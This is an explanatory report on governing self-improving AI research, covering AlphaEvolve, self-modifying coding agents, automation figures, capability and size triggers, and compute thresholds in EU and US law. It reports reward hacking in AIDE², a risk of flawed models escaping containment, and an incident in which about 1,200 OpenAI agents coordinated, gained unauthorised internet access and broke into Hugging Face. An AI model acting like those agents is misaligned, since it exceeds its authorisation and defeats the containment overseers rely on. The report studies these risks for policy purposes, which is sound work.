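# Governing evolutionary and self-improving AI research: compute controls, disclosure and publication norms

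## What evolutionary and self-improving AI research is, and why some want it controlled

Some research uses AI systems to improve AI systems. For example, a program evolves faster code for the chips that train a model, a coding agent (an AI system that programs on its own) rewrites the software it runs on, or a company uses its newest model to work on the next one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion". The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning that each generation of AI helps build a better one.

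Recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a thought experiment for most of its history, but parts of it now run in laboratories and data centres. Researchers, governments and some AI companies have proposed ways to monitor, slow or steer it, from reporting duties to treaties. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of the research, because "self-improvement" covers activities that differ in who carries them out, what they change and how much computing power they need.

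### One turn of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search is a loop that generates many variants of a program or model, scores them, keeps the best and varies those again. Computer scientists have evolved programs this way for decades, using hand-written rules for how a program may change. In newer systems, a large language model reads the earlier attempts and proposes the changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented of these, a system of the same name from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

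A human supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring program that determines which variants are kept. In one case, Google used this method to improve Borg, its scheduler, which assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept more jobs, even if its processors are half idle. To find a better rule for choosing machines, the engineers started from the rule already in use and scored each variant in a simulator that replayed past workloads.

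AlphaEvolve selects a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. The language model proposes a change by specifying a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with. AlphaEvolve applies the change and runs the result through the scoring program, starting with tests that need little compute so that weak candidates drop out early. It then adds the new program to the database with its score. AlphaEvolve is more likely to select high-scoring programs as the next parent, but it also keeps a variety of programs in use, because a search that builds only on the current best program tends to get stuck. The loop repeats for thousands of proposals.

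The winning rule for Borg gives each machine a score of −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that a job would take and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The sum of the last two is smallest when *c* equals *m*, so the rule also favours machines on which the job would take equal shares of both free resources. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, then installed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

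AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the language model that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits. This made the routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers had needed. AlphaEvolve also made a routine for the attention step in running a model 32% faster. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for TPUs, Google's AI chips, though other design software independently found the same redundancy.

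These gains are real but small. Novikov and colleagues themselves call them "moderate" and say an improvement takes months to feed back into the next AlphaEvolve. Google has since relied on the tool more heavily, and by May 2026 it was a regular part of designing the next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). People can also run a similar system without Google's permission. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

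The method works only if a scoring program can automatically tell good answers from bad ones, and writing a good scoring program is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions.

### Agents that edit their own code

AlphaEvolve improves the program its user gives it, while a self-modifying agent edits its own code or instructions and keeps the changes that raise its score. The idea of self-modification goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. No practical system can produce such proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

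The system starts with one simple coding agent, built around a language model that never changes. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of working agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature for itself and writes that feature into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent, called the child, on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive; otherwise the system discards it.

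After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that spans several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search found improvements that a good engineer might think of, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose among them. The improvements also carried over to models that weren't used in the search. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

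Two comparison runs showed that self-editing and the archive both contributed to the gains. In one, the original agent did all the editing, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and let each agent build only on its predecessor, so a bad edit hampered every later agent. The full system recovered from such setbacks, and the winning agent's lineage included two dips in score. But the language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed, a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the result still fell short of the best closed commercial agents of the time.

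The researchers ran everything in sandboxes, with time limits and a record of every change. They also warned that if the benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, the loop can amplify the flaw from one generation to the next. This hazard is why this kind of research is a policy concern.

Several successors appeared in 2026, and the most ambitious changes what the agent may edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written procedure turned failure logs into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the editable code, so that an agent can alter how it improves as well as how it works. The new system did about as well as the old one on Polyglot, but it had an advantage outside programming. Its score at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0 to 71% on test papers, although it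 started at zero partly because the initial agent could not produce answers in the required format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored a median of 0 on the same task. A version that the researchers customised by hand reached 59%, which was not significantly different statistically from the new system's 71%.

The more interesting test in *Hyperagents* was whether skill at improving agents would transfer to a new field. The team took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and set them to produce better agents for grading mathematics, which was new to them. The evolved agents succeeded, whereas the unevolved starting agent had made no progress. This is evidence that the agents had become better at improving other agents, which is closer to true recursive self-improvement. However, the experiments used frozen models and fixed tests, and *Hyperagents* states that the results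 "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI research. Weco AI's system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does machine-learning work. Every candidate gets the same budget, so a higher score must come from a better method rather than more spending, and the system uses hidden data to decide whether to keep each rewrite. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of a production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended job, fell from 55% to 32%.

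Nobody had set that last result as a goal for the loop, and it is good news. It is unclear whether the process accelerates. When the researchers had an evolved agent do the rewriting, they could not distinguish its performance from that of the human-built agent, and further runs to settle the question were too expensive. Other teams are making the remaining fixed parts evolve too. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 project cited in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), evolves agents and their evaluators together.

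### What the loops consume

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or experiment on AI systems. Researchers count it in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to get through 10^25 FLOP, but ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

Training compute produces a model, inference compute runs it, and experimental compute tests research ideas. The Darwin Gödel Machine used no training compute because its language model was already trained. It used compute to run that model and to test the modified agents it produced. AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. The categories overlap when testing an idea means training a small model.

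Better software also gets more out of existing compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond human level, estimates that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, investment in them grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Multiplied together, these give roughly tenfold yearly growth in what the study calls effective compute. A count of chips would capture only the first two factors. The third comes from software, which automated research is best placed to improve.

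### Three activities under one name

Policy debates often run together three things that call for different treatment.

Evolutionary search with a fixed language model can produce a new scheduling rule or mathematical construction, but it does not make the model more capable. University groups and ordinary businesses do this work, much of it unrelated to AI.

A self-modifying agent improves during a run, but the underlying model does not change and limits how much the agent can improve. The experiments so far needed access to commercial models and a budget for testing, but not a data centre full of chips.

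When companies use their models to build successors, they change the model itself. The AI writes training code, prepares data and runs experiments to produce a new, more capable system that can take over more of the same work. This is automated AI research in the full sense, and it happens inside a handful of firms with very large amounts of compute, often on models the public has not seen.

The activities do contribute to one another. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search that uses a fixed model, shortened the training of later Gemini models. Still, a rule against "AI that improves AI" would cover a doctoral student running CodeEvolve, while a rule against self-modifying software could miss a company whose models design their successors without changing their own code.

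### How far companies have automated their research

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published some of the most specific figures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites its reports that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an Anthropic figure of over 90%. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share is a better indicator of RSI than the share of code, but it is Anthropic's own estimate and relies on ratings by its own models. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in almost all technical work, but don't give comparable percentages.

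The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to research progress. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave several reasons in a July note: AI may write longer code for the same function, much of the extra code may have little value, and researchers may produce it partly because it is fun. Research also depends on compute as well as labour, so even a large increase in researchers' productivity speeds up research by a smaller amount. When Anthropic released its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, it put the overall speedup of its research at "well short of" a doubling.

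Estimates differ on how much faster staff would have to work for progress to double. Anthropic said the boost would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed. An analyst at the safety group Redwood Research was very sceptical of this, and guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. METR guessed in a note that it would take a 3.5-fold acceleration. The spread between these guesses shows how little anyone outside the companies can infer from productivity figures.

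Benchmarks measure the pace of progress more directly, but imperfectly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, reports that Anthropic's models improved 1.86 times faster after one release than before it, on an index that combines many tests. The ratio rises to 4.28 if the comparison starts one release later, so the estimate depends heavily on a single strong model, Mythos. METR's later assessment, from November 2026, found that Anthropic's models made benchmark gains in one year that would earlier have taken two. The evidence has therefore moved towards a real speedup, at least at one company. That speedup is still far short of an explosion in AI progress, and Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached the level that would set one off, though newer systems are probably getting close.

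### Why some researchers want controls

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote that paper with others, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their argument starts from a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They calculate that once AI reaches expert level at a running cost like today's, the compute of one leading company could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies employ now.

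Several things work against acceleration, since easy discoveries run out, some tasks are hard to automate, training runs take months, and good data may become scarce. Whether progress speeds up or fades after full automation depends partly on the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues think these returns favour acceleration, though the data are limited. Compute for experiments may be the tightest limit. Software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if the experiments needed to find improvements must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It could if small experiments predict large results well enough, but nobody yet has the data to tell which is true.

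The paper sets out three risks if acceleration comes. One is that capabilities could outrun society's ability to steer and adapt to them. Another is that defences often depend on physical work that AI cannot speed up much. AI might speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

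Humans could also lose oversight of the research. People who no longer do the work have fewer chances to notice problems and eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. A flawed model could pass its flaws on to its successors or escape its containment. Chan and colleagues point to an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on security tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that containment has failed in present systems, but it does not show that self-improvement was the cause, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that it was.

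The remaining danger is that AI could erode checks on power. Courts, rival companies and other states can restrain an actor only while it cannot vastly outthink them. A modest lead in AI might become a decisive military lead, which gives rivals a reason to strike early. A government that has automated its key functions also needs fewer people's cooperation to seize or hold power. None of this is certain. AI could speed up safety research too, and the spread of capable systems could keep power dispersed.

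### The sceptical reading

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that AI systems can improve themselves in a closed loop. He accepts that models have become much better at code and mathematics, but attributes much of this to a training method that rewards answers a computer can check. Benchmarks consist largely of the same kind of problem. Gains on checkable tasks do not imply gains in the other abilities that research requires, such as deciding which question to ask. Every improvement loop needs some signal in place of human judgment, and today's models cannot generate equally good signals for every part of their own design.

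Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed beside its own loudspeaker. He argues that many copies of one model, left to themselves, converge on the same ideas, while sustained improvement needs variety. His best evidence is an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to abandon an approach and start over. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, commissioned METR's assessment and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence.

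Much of the research described above supports his view. AlphaEvolve needs a human to write the test, and the Darwin Gödel Machine stalls without an archive to keep its population varied. But the archive also partly addresses his complaint about convergence, and AIDE² made some of its largest gains in weather forecasting, a kind of problem absent from the tasks that shaped it. On judgment, Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. The sceptical case establishes that present systems have a bottleneck. The real disagreement is about how long it will last. Settling that would take figures on how companies divide their spending among researchers, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, most of which only the companies hold.

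## Which research a rule covers: definitions and capability triggers

Every rule about this research needs a trigger, the fact that brings a duty into force. Nobody has a simple way to measure self-improvement, so lawmakers, companies and researchers have looked instead at what the research does, how much of it runs without people, how capable the model is, and how big the developer is. Some laws also use training compute, which has its own problems.

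The choice now matters in California, where legislators introduced a package on 7 December 2026 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). *RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), goes through two bills introduced that day: AB 1, which treats RSI as a catastrophic risk, and SB 27, which would limit the share of compute that companies use for AI research. It mentions a third, SB 11, as the outright moratorium. Applying any of these bills would require some way to tell RSI from ordinary engineering.

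### Defining the activity

The obvious way to define what a rule covers is to describe the activity it forbids or regulates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to write guidance for developers and governments, has a fairly careful definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). It covers an AI system that can improve "its own architecture, training process, or underlying code". The improvements must make the system meaningfully more capable, and the improved version must then make further improvements, so that the gains compound.

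This is a good description, but almost every phrase causes problems when it is used as a legal test. For example, when a company's model writes the training code for the next model, the current model does not change. A lawyer for the company could argue that "its own" does not apply because the model improved its successor, not itself. If the drafters drop "its own" to close that gap, the text covers every piece of software that helps anyone build AI.

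"Meaningfully" has no numerical threshold. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is worth a lot of money to Google but is a small step towards an intelligence explosion. The requirement that gains compound is even harder to apply, because compounding takes several rounds to observe. Even in the controlled runs of AIDE², it remained unclear whether gains compounded, and a regulator would have to determine this for a whole company.

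An older formula avoids the problem of compounding because it covers a single round of improvement, as well as copying. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, agreed that an AI system should need "explicit human approval and assistance" before it copies or improves itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) starts from this formula. The formula permits anything that a human approves and helps with, so how much it restricts depends on what approval involves.

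The Institute for Security and Technology expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) to come through gradual gains in models, tools and the software that connects agents, rather than in one breakthrough. It acknowledges that experts have not agreed which signals should prompt closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post for the same institute, Krystal Jackson asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. That question seems more promising for a rule-writer than what RSI essentially is, because an inspector can check which files an agent may edit, who approves the edits and whether the result goes into the next round.

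### Counting the humans

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations use the term for a scenario in which a model can "design its own successor without human input". Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and SB 27 implement the recommendations and in some places go further.

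This wording would not cover most ordinary research, and it probably would not cover the companies' work for a long time either. Bodkin and colleagues report that in August 2026 AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development but led only about a quarter. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work that AI "leads". A company could therefore automate nearly all of its research and development, keep a few engineers to approve the results, and still comply with the rule.

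A statute would also need to choose between regulating what a model can do and regulating what a company does with it. The first kind of rule applies as soon as the ability exists, even if the company never uses it, while the second applies only once staff have stepped back from the work. The state could therefore gain the power to act months earlier under the first.

Human approval may also mean very little. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose making comprehension the trigger. Independent auditors would pick a contribution, such as a change to the training recipe or a finished experiment, and the people responsible would explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral candidate defends a thesis. Those people would need to understand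 thoroughly the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it. They would need only good familiarity with the findings, and they wouldn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because the whole industry understands that poorly.

If the group fails, it stops developing that contribution and holds back any release that depends on it until the problem is fixed. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything. This gives a company a definite point at which to stop, which the published automation figures do not. But it tests only a sample of the work and would not catch an acceleration that the staff fully understood.

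### Measuring the model

Companies' own safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" level for self-improvement at a model that would help researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineering assistant. A model at that level required stronger security. The "Critical" level was full automation of AI research, indicated either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

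In March 2025, Anthropic split its single threshold for AI research in two. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one was the ability to speed up AI scaling dramatically. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework similarly distinguished a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress from one that could replace, at a comparable cost, any Google team working to improve AI.

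These thresholds combine two measurements. Before anyone relies on a model, testers can check whether it can do a junior researcher's job, but they can observe faster progress only after it has happened. OpenAI's version required several months of faster progress, by which time the company would already have built the system the threshold was supposed to warn about.

It is also hard to tell how much of a change in pace is due to AI. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". A legal trigger based on pace would need both the speed and the share due to AI, and outsiders can't check that share because of Anthropic's redactions.

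More data alone would not solve this. Chan and colleagues propose tracking research automation through measures such as performance on research tasks, savings in compute and the views of staff. Bodkin and colleagues reply that someone must still decide which value indicates too much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have capability thresholds in their frameworks and have published figures on productivity, their use of agents and how often people intervene, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

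### Why researchers doubt red lines

A red line is a threshold that should trigger a government response. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford about the idea. The interviews covered which milestones would signal recursive self-improvement (RSI), what companies would do with the resulting models and how governments should respond.

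Most of the 25 interviewees considered automating AI research a serious risk, but the reported counts differ. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that 20 ranked it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues, citing a figure in the study itself, count 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Sixteen people expressed scepticism at some point that improvements would feed on each other recursively. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the matter, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI matched the labour of human researchers. Twenty-five interviews cannot establish how common these views are in the field, but the reasons people gave are useful.

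The group split on red lines. Their main difficulty was that a precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain and abstract danger less well. Bodkin and colleagues quote one researcher as saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that worries people.

The interviewees proposed milestones that illustrate the problem, such as top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad or an AI system that trains and deploys a new model by itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since announced Olympiad results on a par with those of the best humans. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has built an agent that modifies code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and repeats the process. A law triggered by the Olympiad milestone would already be in force, and one triggered by an AI that trains models by itself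 might have applied to Karpathy before it applied to any company.

Interviewees repeatedly cited METR's task horizon, a continuous measure which rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete alone, in terms of how long they take people. It has doubled about every six months since 2019, and some analysts put the recent doubling time nearer four months. A legislature could set a threshold, such as a week of independent work. But the measurement becomes less reliable as models approach the range where a legislature would want the threshold, because it is hard to assemble test tasks that take people several days.

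A further obstacle may remain even if tests improve. The sceptics in Field's study thought that AI still lacked something like memory, taste or the ability to produce truly new ideas. If they are right, what is missing would also be the hardest thing to write a threshold test for, because even experienced scientists cannot reliably pick the ideas that will change a field, and nobody has an answer key.

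Field describes a path in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then collaborates with them, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. This last phase begins when results improve if people step out of the process. That boundary is more precise than most, and a company could find it by experiment. But a rule to keep people involved would start to slow the company down at the same point, so a company that measured it would have a strong reason not to report it.

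The interviewees disagreed about red lines, but they all wanted the government and public to know more about AI development, and the government to get better at forecasting it. Field recommends that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, run its own task-horizon benchmark. A later red line could then at least be based on a measurement that doesn't depend on a company's press release.

Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research, only four expected a public release. If companies keep these models secret, a rule triggered by a product launch would apply too late or never.

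### The size of the developer

AB 1 avoids some of these difficulties by first defining which companies it covers. It builds on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), AB 1's strongest duties apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Those companies would also have to accept state-assigned inspectors.

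The older law defined a large developer by annual revenue above $500 million. Spending is the better test for this purpose, because a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research may sell very little, but its research budget still reflects its activity.

Under AB 1, a developer would also have to check whether a frontier model poses a catastrophic risk before its own staff start using it, as well as before release. Because the bill counts RSI as such a risk, its definition of RSI affects only what developers must look for, while size and a compute threshold determine which developers must look. A bad definition would probably lead to a poor risk assessment. Under a moratorium such as SB 11, it could ban a harmless project or exempt a dangerous one.

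SB 27 targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A relative size test like this doesn't go out of date as a fixed sum does, and it excludes small companies. But the sixth-place laboratory could be doing much the same work as the fifth, and a company might drop off the list because a rival sped up.

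Fixed spending thresholds quickly become outdated in this field. At the rates of improvement in chips and algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the compute cost of a given result falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. If a project spent $100 million on compute today, someone could repeat it for about $5 million in two years. The threshold would still cover frontier companies, which spend more every year, but it would miss companies that repeat their work later.

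None of these bills is law, and Congress may limit what states can do. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Nobody has formally introduced it. If it passed as written, courts would have to decide which state laws specifically regulate model development.

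### Five examples

A trigger is easiest to judge against actual projects, such as the following five. The first is hyperparameter search, a routine part of machine learning in which software tries out settings such as the learning rate and keeps those that work best. In the second, AlphaEvolve speeds up a kernel, a small routine that runs on a chip. The third is a university's self-modifying agent, which runs on a rented commercial model. In the fourth, a company's coding agents build its next model while its staff supervise. The fifth is an artificial-life simulation, in which small programs copy themselves with errors and compete for memory.

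| Project | Activity: AI that improves AI | Automation: a model designs its successor without human input | Capability: the model passes a research threshold | Size: over $100 million a year on frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search | Catches it if the search software counts as AI | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only at a large developer |
| AlphaEvolve and a chip kernel | Catches it | Misses it, since people set the task and the scoring program | Depends on the model that proposes the edits | Catches it, since Google runs it |
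| University's self-modifying agent | Catches it | Unclear: the agent rewrites itself, but the model stays fixed | Depends on the rented model | Misses it |
| Company's agents building its next model | Catches it, unless "itself" excludes a successor | Misses it while staff supervise | Catches it if testing covers internal models | Catches it |
| Artificial-life simulation | Misses it, unless the rule also covers copying | Misses it, since no AI model is involved | Misses it | Misses it at a university |

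The rule in the automation column gives the oddest results. During a run, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced each new agent without human involvement. If a court read "model" broadly enough to include an agent's code, the rule would cover this university experiment but not a company whose engineers still approve the work on its next model. A narrower reading would exclude both the experiment and the company.

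The results of capability tests also depend on the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues more than doubled the university agent's score on SWE-bench without changing its language model, so a test with the original, simple agent would have badly underestimated what the model could do. A threshold therefore has to specify that software, but the developer who runs the test cannot know what customers will later build.

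A rule that tests for both size and capability works better than one that tests for either alone. The size test exempts the university and its simulation, and the capability test separates a company's routine tuning from agents that could take over its research. Both tests together would still miss a small group that downloads a strong open model and builds a better agent around it, because the group spends too little to count as a large developer and the company that released the model tested it before the new agent existed.

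## Training-compute thresholds and what they miss

Training compute is easier to use as a regulatory trigger than tests of what a model can do, because those tests require a finished model, while a company can calculate compute from the model's size and the amount of data before training begins. The European Union, California and New York all use it to decide which models their rules cover. It is a good way to find companies that train very large models, but it misses a lot of research that improves AI without a large training run.

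### Why lawmakers count compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the main case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or talent. Frontier training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Chips are also physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Only a few companies make them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

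The paper rates compute high on all four properties. It rates algorithms low on how easily an authority could detect their use or restrict access to them, because copying a published method takes almost no effort.

Self-improving research is hard to control through compute because it usually produces an algorithm. Google's evolved scheduling rule fits on one line. A government could slow the search for such a rule by restricting chips, but anyone who read the result could use it. Important discoveries also don't always need unusual amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much compute as earlier researchers already had available.

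A training-compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train one model. The developer can calculate this number, although Sastry and colleagues warned that the methods were not fully standardised. A count of chips instead indicates what their owner could train, and tracking chips is a separate policy.

### The thresholds in law and in bills

The threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). California used it in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and again in SB 53, which he signed in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

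| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | How it treats later changes to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in application | 10^23 FLOP suggests a general-purpose model; above 10^25, the law presumes high-impact capabilities | Counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data |
| California SB 53 | Law | Above 10^26 | Counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
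| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Same wording as SB 53 |
| California AB 1 | Bill | 10^25 | Presumably as in SB 53, which it amends |
| California SB 27 | Bill | Above 10^25 | A change to the model's weights restarts a waiting period |

The European law has two thresholds and is the most flexible of these, whereas the American laws have a single cut-off. The lower European threshold, 10^23, is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says it is not an absolute rule. At the higher threshold, 10^25, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. A company can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for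 general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains.

The laws also differ on work done after the first training run, which matters when models help build other models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, says that the 10^26 figure covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. But a company or institution counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute, so a university that downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it a little does not qualify.

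SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which would have created a new covered model if it used 3×10^25 operations, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The European guidelines use a ratio instead. They generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

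Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a harder case because the small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the European guidelines, the original model's compute counts toward whether the distilled model is classed as general-purpose. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but legislators removed that clause and adopted California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). At the same time, they dropped a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million.

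The European count also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the test as covering all compute that directly contributes to updates of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This would count some of the compute that one generation of AI uses to help build the next, but the amounts are small. A model with 100 billion parameters in use would need about 2×10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), only 2% of the European threshold.

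### The compute of an evolutionary run

An evolutionary search spends compute on writing candidates and on scoring them. The total is

*C* = *N* × (2*PT* + *S*)

where *N* is the number of candidates, *T* is the number of tokens the model processes for each one, *P* is the number of active parameters and *S* is the compute needed to score one candidate. Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and these are the active ones. The 2 is there because each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The formula leaves out some extra work on very long prompts, but it is close enough to show the order of magnitude.

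A hypothetical search might generate 10,000 candidates of 50,000 tokens each, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. Writing one candidate takes 2 × 10^11 × 5×10^4 = 10^16 FLOP, so writing all of them takes 10^20. If scoring takes little compute, as it does when the candidate is a short program and the test is a quick simulation, the whole search uses about 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^25 threshold. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second could finish it in 28 hours, though real chips rarely reach their full speed.

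The compute used to run an evolutionary search would not count as training compute under SB 53 or the AI Act, because the model that writes the candidates doesn't change. Making the search a million times larger would still add nothing to the total measured against either law's threshold.

The calculation changes when each candidate is a new way to train a model, because the natural way to score it is to train a small model with it and test the result. Suppose this takes 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a model with about 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of text. The compute used to write the candidates is then negligible, and a run with 10,000 candidates takes 10,000 × 10^21 = 10^25 FLOP.

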